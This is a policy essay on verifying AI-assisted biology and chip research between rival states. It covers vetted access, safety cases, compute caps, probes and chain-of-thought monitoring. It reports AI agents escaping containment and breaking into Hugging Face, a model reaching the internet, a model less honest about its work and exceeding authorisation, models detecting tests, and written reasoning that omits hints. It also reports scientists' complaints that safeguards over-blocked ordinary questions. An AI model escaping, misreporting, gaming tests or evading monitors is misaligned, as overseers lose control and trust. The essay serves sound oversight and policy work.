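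Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks about the organisation and what it plans to do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company, after a review of their biosafety and security. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for the most advanced work. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to use it since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). When the model launched in April, Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that worked to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security.

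| System | Who can use it for biology | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | A classifier blocks most research tasks, and Opus 5 answers them |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | Fewer safeguards, with monitoring for misuse |
| OpenAI's general models | Anyone, with a separate tier for vetted organisations | Standard safeguards for the public, which OpenAI relaxes for some institutions |
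| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations that OpenAI has vetted | No public access |

The companies decide who qualifies and monitor what those users do. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is also preparing a system to run automated monitoring on data stored on the customer's own computers. This partly resembles the information barriers used in arms control, because the customer's secrets could stay on its premises. But Anthropic would design the monitoring, so a rival government would have no reason to trust it.

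Outside scrutiny of the models is uneven. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. For the previous version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for letting outsiders assess several other risks but disclosing no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The review calls this a serious gap because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its conclusion. It also recommends giving the model more computation during tests, or showing how its scores change with the amount of computation. A model often does better with more time to work on a problem, and an attacker could pay for that time.

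### How much AI helps novices

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, for which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and tried to teach themselves the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

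The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a user who had got past the safeguards. Nobody gave the participants written procedures or told them which materials to use. The main test was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

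| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It seems to have helped with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference across all participants could have been due to chance. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 6 percent of the time. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

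The models were least helpful in assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone handle the equipment helped more than reading about it. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

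Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The main result alone is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6 percent to just under 9 percent.

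A determined attacker could spend years rather than eight weeks and could pay for better instruction, but might lack the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. The larger uncertainty is about newer models, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what Mythos or GPT-Rosalind could do for a beginner.

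While the trial was running, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The trial's result does not make that decision wrong, because a company that waits for clear evidence may release the model before that evidence arrives.

### How much AI helps experts

An expert already has the manual skills that most of the novices lacked, and may only need a better idea or help with a failed experiment. Advice is therefore more useful to experts, at least until robots can do the manual work. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.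 Both judgements depend mostly on what experts could do with the model, and no public trial has measured that in a laboratory.

Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity on its models and found about 35 research efforts that it considered potentially concerning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic described five cases in detail. One user wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Others worked on bird flu in mammals, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, or on venoms. The users had got around regional blocks and tried to disguise the purpose of their work.

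All the people involved were working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not assert that they intended harm. Anthropic also conceded that the cases proved the models were capable but did not prove that anyone would use the results in a weapon. Some of the scientists may have been doing legitimate research that their governments had approved.

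These cases show a weakness in vetting. A check on an applicant's employer and qualifications should keep out most novices, but a working scientist at a respectable institute may pass it easily. An applicant working for a state weapons programme might even have a government's help in looking respectable. Vetting would then have to rely on what scientists do after they get access, which is harder to judge than their credentials.

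The cases also support the idea that inspectors could monitor biology through AI use, since Anthropic found the 35 efforts without visiting a laboratory. The company argues that AI providers will increasingly see signs of danger that governments cannot. But nobody knows how many efforts it missed, and a scientist who ran a model on private computers would not appear in its records.

### Objections from scientists

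Many researchers thought the first safeguards went too far. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would pass questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist was more worried that Anthropic's warnings would lead governments to impose similar limits on every model, and perhaps on existing biotechnology, which would delay new treatments for decades.

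The medical benefits could be large. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes several projects that used Claude models. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists shortened one component of a cancer therapy by about 70 percent, and immune cells then produced roughly ten times as many of the receptors that detect cancer. Enveda cut the time it takes to check its manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three. The companies reported these results themselves, and most of the treatments are still experimental. Axios noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had completed the large final trials that regulators normally require.

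Anthropic has responded to the complaints by blocking fewer requests and opening Mythos to vetted biologists. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore seem to hinder science as a whole only slightly. They could still greatly hinder the few people who study dangerous viruses and poisons, including those who make vaccines and antidotes. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI is helping some of them by paying for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for pandemic preparedness.

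Anthropic also announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). These make access cheaper, but they don't help a virologist whose questions are blocked. How quickly a small university or a hospital in a poor country can get through the vetting matters more. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers, and a programme for institutions with existing contracts will be easiest for large institutions to use.

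The reply is convincing for most medical research, which does not need help with the most dangerous microbes. It is weaker for research on those microbes, where the same experiment may be essential for developing a vaccine and useful for building a weapon. Scientists who study them will have to accept some delay, which the companies could reduce by publishing how many applicants they reject and how long approval takes.

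### Mirror life

Scientists have proposed that some research should be closed to everyone. One example is the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought the technology was probably at least a decade away.

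Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research toward mirror life should stop. Few people defend making a complete mirror organism, so the disagreement is mostly about the steps that lead to one. Hardly anyone wants to ban mirror versions of individual molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some scientists would stop before anyone built the more complex parts that a mirror cell would need, while others think this would end valuable research far too early. As of 2026, the restraint still appears to be voluntary, and no country is known to have outlawed creating mirror life.

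Vetted access makes little sense for creating mirror organisms, because no one would be approved to do it. A company could have every version of its model refuse to help, including the version for trusted biologists. A jointly verified laboratory would have no reason to make a mirror organism either, though inspectors could look for signs that someone was trying. Mirror organisms are an unusually easy case because the technology to make them does not exist yet and no industry depends on it.

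### Controls outside the model

A person who gets dangerous advice from an AI still has to carry it out, and many projects start with ordering DNA from a supplier. Careful suppliers compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous microbes and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but some don't, and the checks can fail. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

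The US government has tried to improve the screening of DNA orders by attaching conditions to research funding. Rules issued in 2024 would have required federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise them. Funding conditions do not bind privately funded buyers, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer can avoid suppliers for some work.

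Automated laboratories could remove the obstacle that stopped most novices in the trial. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. AI already works well with such equipment. TechRadar reports that BigHat Biosciences combined Claude with automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 versions of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. A beginner who could rent similar machines would need much less manual skill. But the operator could see every order and material, so a cloud laboratory is a good place to check what customers are doing. No American law appears to require such checks specifically for cloud laboratories.

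Older rules require any American laboratory that holds certain dangerous microbes, whoever funds it, to register with the government, accept inspections and let the FBI check its staff. Another policy covers research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It began in May 2025, according to UMBC's university guide, *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. The policy applies to institutions with federal funding, which set up their own committees to identify and review such work.

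The same executive order called for changes to that policy the day before it was due to take effect. *IRE Overview*, guidance for university researchers, advised them to keep following the existing rules until the government provided more detail. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has separately proposed to extend its safety guidelines to all biological hazards and cut the paperwork for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment*. American rules on the most dangerous experiments are therefore still changing, and they would need to be settled before an agreement with China could rely on them.

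### How vetted access differs from an inspected laboratory

Under the smallpox rules, WHO approves each project before it starts, and scientists do the work in one of two buildings that WHO inspects. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly approve organisations rather than individual projects. The model runs in a data centre, but the scientists do their experiments on their own premises. The company can read what they ask the model but cannot see what materials they have, so a scientist could describe a vaccine project and use the answers for something else.

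The companies decide most questions of access alone, though the American government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. ERP Today reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval. Unlike that order, which excluded foreigners, joint verification would have to admit a rival's inspectors.

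China has no way to check whether Anthropic enforces its own rules or whether the American government has a version of its models without safeguards for weapons research. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese company. Each government could suspect the other of using vetting to keep out criminals and foreigners while letting its own military use the models without restrictions.

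Parts of the existing vetted-access systems could still be useful in a jointly verified laboratory. A company could make the less restricted version of its model available only on computers inside the approved building, where inspectors from both states could compare the record of a scientist's questions with the materials used. This would catch some deceptions that neither the company nor a visiting inspector could detect alone. It would also require the company to let the rival state, or equipment that state trusted, check the records, which no AI company is known to allow today.

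Nothing similar exists for AI hardware research. Fable's main safeguards cover biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic advertises that its new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. Those devices were presumably not AI chips, but the public can ask Fable for more help with electronics than with viruses. A company could add a classifier for chip design and give vetted engineers a version without it. Vetting them would be fairly easy, because only a few companies design leading AI chips. But an agreement would be meant to slow those same companies' progress, so giving them the more capable version would defeat the purpose unless they could use it only under inspection.

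## Safety cases, resource caps and interpretability requirements for an approved laboratory

Engineers in an inspected laboratory could still propose projects too dangerous to run, so the two governments would need a way to decide which to approve. They could ask each applicant for a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. They could also cap the chips, prototypes and AI systems available to a project, and require that people be able to follow what the project's AI is doing. AI companies have begun to apply versions of these conditions to their own models, but no rival states appear to have applied them to a shared laboratory.

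### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim precise enough for somebody to disprove, such as "No AI system will send data out of this building during the 90-day project." A reviewer can then look for ways data might get out. The applicant divides the claim into smaller ones, for example that the computers have no outside connection and that nobody can carry out a storage device. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a search of the building or the results of attempted break-outs. The applicant must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. This argument can fail even if all the evidence is sound, for example if nobody has considered a hidden radio transmitter.

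*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as covering a particular operational setting. A case for an AI that lays out circuits on isolated computers would therefore not cover the same AI answering questions from the public. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, so an applicant should expect experts to challenge it.

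Older industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Aviation regulators expect any system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of the aircraft's parts, and design the aircraft so that one failure does not cause another. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developer cannot make the same calculation.

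A safety case can also be completed without a serious examination of the hazards. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had left about 40 percent of the identified hazards unresolved.

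Much of the evidence about an AI system's safety would come from tests, which are weak evidence about rare events. If an AI behaves well in a million independent tests, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about three times in a million. A laboratory that then gave it 100 million tasks could still see about 300 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The same could happen at a jointly verified laboratory, so any approval should expire after a set period, or sooner if something unexpected happens.

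### What an applicant could argue about its AI

Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an AI system.

| Argument | What the applicant claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | Better prompts or more computing time may reveal abilities that tests missed |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the AI even if it tried | A capable AI may find a gap that the testers did not |
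| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but will not | Nobody can yet verify an AI's goals reliably |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy |

The best safety case for a chip-design project would combine arguments from inability and control. The AI would be good at laying out circuits, not much better than the engineers at anything else, and cut off from the internet. A rival government would find arguments from trustworthiness hard to accept, because it would have to trust an AI that the other side had trained. This favours giving the laboratory an older or more specialised model than the best available.

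### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI began writing safety documentation of this kind after an accident in July 2026, when some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards it for succeeding. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model behaves in new and complicated ways.

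The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training, containing and monitoring a model. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and stop if the rate passes a set threshold. This threshold matters for any safety case because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Developers should also use partly trained models to attack the containment system and find its gaps, store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, and have the monitoring system pause a run automatically when it detects serious trouble.

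Most of these measures would suit a joint laboratory, and foreign inspectors could check uneditable records more easily than they could judge a model's character. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that used a finished model to design chips would need its own guidelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure whether the existing guidelines would be enough, but thinks developers who fully followed them would be far ahead of current practice.

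By November 2026, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, tests found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's process can therefore stop a product, but it did not stop the research, because the company hoped to train later models from the same base. In a hardware laboratory the research itself is the main danger, so a safety case would have to come before the research, not just before the release of its results.

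### Why safety cases may not stop dangerous work

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to slow AI. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. A company that is almost ready to build a dangerous model already has the methods for building it, and a thief could take them before any reviewer blocks the model.

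He also thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to say yes, and companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Vague standards would also allow favouritism. Conversely, he warns that reviewers might delay safe work for so long that an adversary overtook the country that paused.

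His objection about theft is easier to meet in a laboratory than in an ordinary company, because the laboratory can require an applicant's safety case to show that nobody could steal the design, as well as that the AI is under control. His objection about judgement is harder to answer. Reviewers can check whether a room has an internet connection, but they still have to rely partly on guesswork to decide whether an AI is hiding an ability. A joint laboratory should therefore approve only projects whose safety depends mostly on facts that inspectors can check, rather than on the AI's good intentions.

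### Checking that a laboratory follows its safety case

A laboratory might win approval and then ignore what it promised in its safety case. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a developer might do this because following the case is technically difficult or expensive, or because the case forbids a profitable use. An AI approved only for AI development, for example, could not legally run a drug company.

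In one proposed scheme, the developer would submit a plan for training, testing and controlling the AI, and an international body would accept or reject it. Inspectors would then re-run part of the training in a trusted data centre to confirm that it matched the plan. A log that nobody could secretly alter would show whether the developer had carried out the experiments it cited. If the safety case depended on programs that screen the AI's answers, the developer would keep the model in a few secure places where inspectors could confirm that those programs were always running. If the verification technology was not ready, inspectors would have to read the code themselves.

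Scher and Thiergart expect this to work once the technology exists, provided that no frontier AI development happens elsewhere. But checking that a laboratory followed its safety case does not show that the safety case was good. The laboratory could keep every promise in it and still cause a disaster that nobody had considered.

### Who judges when the parties are rivals

OpenAI reviews its own safety cases. Its November account mentions a Safety Advisory Group inside the company and a committee of its foundation's board. A Chinese official would have no reason to accept either as impartial.

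Outside bodies have so far avoided taking on the power to refuse approval. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that OpenAI's proposal for an American law would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not approve or block their release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers its expertise in developing good practice but does not seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. These organisations could agree on how to test a model, but a jointly verified laboratory would also need a body with the power to refuse approval.

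Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a single project run by the US government, in which Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. The project would have to present a safety case at set checkpoints. A team separate from the managers would estimate the risk, and staff could raise objections through a representative who kept them anonymous. A joint laboratory could copy all of this except the source of the board's authority, because no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

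The simplest replacement is to require approval from both an American and a Chinese panel. Suppose each panel independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project. Both would approve it only 4 percent of the time (0.2²). But if each also has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe project, at least one would reject it 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²). Rejecting that many safe projects seems acceptable when wrongly approving a dangerous one could do irreversible harm. In practice the protection would be weaker because the panels would read the same evidence and could make the same mistake. They might also approve each other's projects as favours.

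Each panel would also have reasons to judge unfairly. China's panel might reject a sound American project to stop American chips from improving, and call its objection a safety concern. The two governments could limit this by agreeing on categories of project in advance, so that a panel that rejected one kind of research for its rival would also bar its own engineers from doing it. They could also require written reasons and send factual disputes, such as whether a test used enough samples, to experts from other countries. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's suggestion that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". These would make it harder to disguise a political rejection as a technical one, but the two sides could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

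### What a resource cap limits

Inspectors can enforce a resource cap without judging anyone's intentions, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the volume of reaction vessels. The agreement could limit several of a chip laboratory's inputs.

| Cap | What inspectors count | What it limits | How a laboratory could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips in the building, in H100-equivalents | How fast the site can calculate | Renew the project again and again |
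| Chip-hours | Chips multiplied by hours of use | Total calculation | Finish a forbidden job quickly, before a review |
| Prototype runs | Batches sent to a factory and chips returned | Physical tests, and the supply of new chips | Replace physical tests with simulation |
| AI copies | Copies of an AI model working at once | Research labour | Run fewer copies faster |

To see how these limits interact, suppose that a laboratory has 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. If each chip again achieves 40 percent of its rated 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total over that period (7,776,000 seconds) is:

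10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about thirty times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that MIRI's draft sets for a training run. About 325 chips running for the same period would stay just under the limit, or about 160 if the laboratory used less precise arithmetic that doubled their speed. For further training of an existing model, where the limit is 10²³ FLOP, the laboratory could have only about 32 chips.

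The 10²⁴ limit comes to about 700,000 chip-hours. If the agreement capped only chip-hours, the laboratory could run all 10,000 chips for 70 hours and perhaps finish training before the next inspection. A cap of 325 chips would prevent this, but the laboratory could still use another 700,000 chip-hours every 90 days by continuing the same job. Several sites could also work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. A secure agreement would therefore cap both chips and chip-hours, and apply the caps to totals across renewals and sites.

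Three hundred chips may be too few for chip research. Many chip-design simulations run on ordinary processors, which are much less useful for training AI, but engineers are moving some of the heaviest work to AI chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that 4,000 H100s could replace 40,000 ordinary servers for calculating the mask patterns used in chip factories. At 40 percent of full speed, those 4,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. A cap large enough for these simulations would also allow forbidden training, so inspectors would need to check what the chips were running.

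One way to check compliance is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The laboratory keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify entries, and the laboratory shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Running 10,000 chips for 90 days gives 21.6 million chip-hours. The laboratory would have to account for about 97 percent of them to leave fewer than 700,000 unexplained, and about 99.7 percent to rule out further training of an existing model. The accounting would be much easier for a smaller cluster, because a larger share of its chip-hours could go unexplained without being enough for a dangerous run.

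### Counting AI researchers and prototypes

A limit on training would do little to restrict AI labour. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 working at 10 percent of its full speed could produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. The 325 chips that stay under the training limit could therefore run more than 3,000 copies as AI engineers, day and night.

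Inspectors would struggle to count copies of the AI, because one copy can start others or work at twice the speed. They could instead limit the total number of tokens, which the laboratory's computers can record. But an agreement would also have to limit how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI may produce more valuable work with far fewer tokens.

Westover suggests simpler limits on AI research in general. As a temporary measure, American law could forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. It could also cut spending on computing for AI research to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, a tenfold cut would make AI research about five times slower. A cut-off date seems well suited to a joint laboratory because two rivals can agree on it quickly. They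 would still have to confirm that the laboratory was using the old model and that nobody had improved it since.

Caps on prototype chips also need to be set carefully. Factories often process wafers in batches of 25, and each wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so a single batch could give the laboratory 1,500 chips. If each was twice as fast as an H100, the batch would add 3,000 H100-equivalents, almost ten times the 325 that stay under the training limit. The agreement could require the laboratory to count prototypes towards its compute cap, destroy most of them after testing, or leave out the circuits that make them useful for AI.

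These caps don't limit what engineers learn, so they do more to stop the laboratory from becoming a secret AI factory than to stop it from inventing a dangerous chip.

In a biology laboratory, where a single AI answer can matter, the agreement could instead limit the number of experiments, the microbes researchers may use and the changes they may make to them. It could also require separate approval for each change that might make a virus more contagious.

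### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model to explain why it acts as it does. OpenAI already monitors its most capable models with probes, which are small programs that recognise patterns in a model's internal numbers. Engineers collect examples of those numbers while the model behaves well and while it misbehaves, then adjust the probe until it can tell the two kinds apart.

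Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI checks activity at every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. When an alert indicates a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.

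The automated investigators are necessary because even a very accurate probe would raise too many false alarms for people to examine. The 325 chips in the example could produce about 14 billion tokens a day, so a probe that raised a false alarm on one token in a million would raise 14,000 a day. An automated investigator that dismissed 99.9 percent of these would leave a manageable 14 for people to examine, though it might also dismiss some real violations.

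OpenAI's own results with its new monitoring system are encouraging. It replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the system, which sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the designers knew what had happened. A better test came in September 2026, when a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But monitoring didn't stop the model from reaching the internet, so a laboratory would also need strong containment.

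Probes are better at recognising known kinds of misbehaviour than at explaining a model. A probe tuned to detect hacking may miss an AI that secretly adds a flaw to a chip. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on verbalizable representations, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to things it could put into words. If inspectors could read these patterns reliably, they might detect reasoning that the model did not write down, but they could still miss any processing that had no equivalent in words.

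A probe works only on the model it was made for, and making one requires access to that model's parameters. This would create a further problem for two rival states. The American company that owned the model would have to either build the probe itself or let Chinese engineers work with the parameters. China might accept the company's probe if it could test the probe on its own examples inside a trusted data centre.

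### Reading its written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector or another AI can read this "chain of thought". OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model whose written reasoning includes a plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

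The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. Using a method called CoT-Control, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. This helps inspectors, because a model that can't easily control its written reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of it. But a model can leave things out without trying to. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints to test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only about a quarter of the time.

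The method may also become less useful as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and concluded that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, therefore propose that companies show, before a model crosses the first of several agreed capability thresholds, that they can still monitor it.

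They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Two governments could avoid some of these problems by testing every model on the same secret texts in a shared data centre. They would still need tests of reasoning and chip design, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in engineering ability.

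If the automated grader that rewards a model during training can see its written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's September guidelines would hide the reasoning from automated graders for this reason. An approved laboratory could require this of any model it used, but inspectors would have to examine the model's training, which may have finished years before the laboratory opened.

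### Requiring designs that people can understand

An agreement could go further and exclude any AI whose reasoning people could not follow. In practice, this would mean refusing models that reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. Inspectors could check a model's design for this more easily than they could judge the model's honesty. But the rule would guarantee only that people could read the model's stated reasoning, which could still omit something important.

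The rule could also cover what the AI produces. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and colleagues used AI to design wireless circuits with almost random-looking shapes. Some performed better than conventional designs, although Sengupta said people could not really understand them. An AI with bad goals could hide a weakness in such a layout, such as a circuit that lets somebody switch off the monitoring equipment.

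Engineers can check some designs without understanding every detail. In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that a circuit does what its specification requires. Many circuits have too many possible inputs to test them all. One that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, and trying a million billion of them every second would take about ten million billion years. A proof covers every input, but it does not cover anything the specification leaves out, such as whether the chip's power use leaks secret data. People would still have to understand what the chip was for and what could go wrong.

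This requirement would reduce performance somewhat, because engineers would reject good designs that nobody could explain. A company would normally object, but the loss might be welcome under an agreement meant to slow AI hardware. The tradeoff is harder in biology. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 produced working viruses. Those viruses cannot infect people and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. For viruses that do infect people, a laboratory should refuse to build any sequence whose likely effects its scientists can't explain, even if the AI predicts that it would make a good vaccine.

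### An invented application

The following application, its figures and the decisions on it are invented. An American company asks to use a jointly verified laboratory to design a better connection between an AI chip and its memory. The new connection would use 30 percent less electricity than the current one, which accounts for a third of the chip's power use, so the whole chip would use 10 percent less. The company asks for 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, 2,000 copies of an AI model released a year earlier, and two prototype runs of complete AI chips.

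The laboratory's safety case claims that the project will not let an AI escape human control and will not give anyone a better AI chip without the consent of both governments. An American panel and a Chinese panel examine the smaller claims that support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot reach the outside world | No internet connection, and a three-week attempt to break out failed | Accepted for this model, for 90 days |
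| The chips will run only approved work | Records that explain 90 percent of chip-hours | Rejected |
| The design cannot leave without consent | Files that need a key from each government, and searches of staff | Accepted for files, but not for what engineers remember |
| The chip does only what its specification requires | Tests on a sample of inputs | Rejected, because nobody can explain part of the AI's layout |

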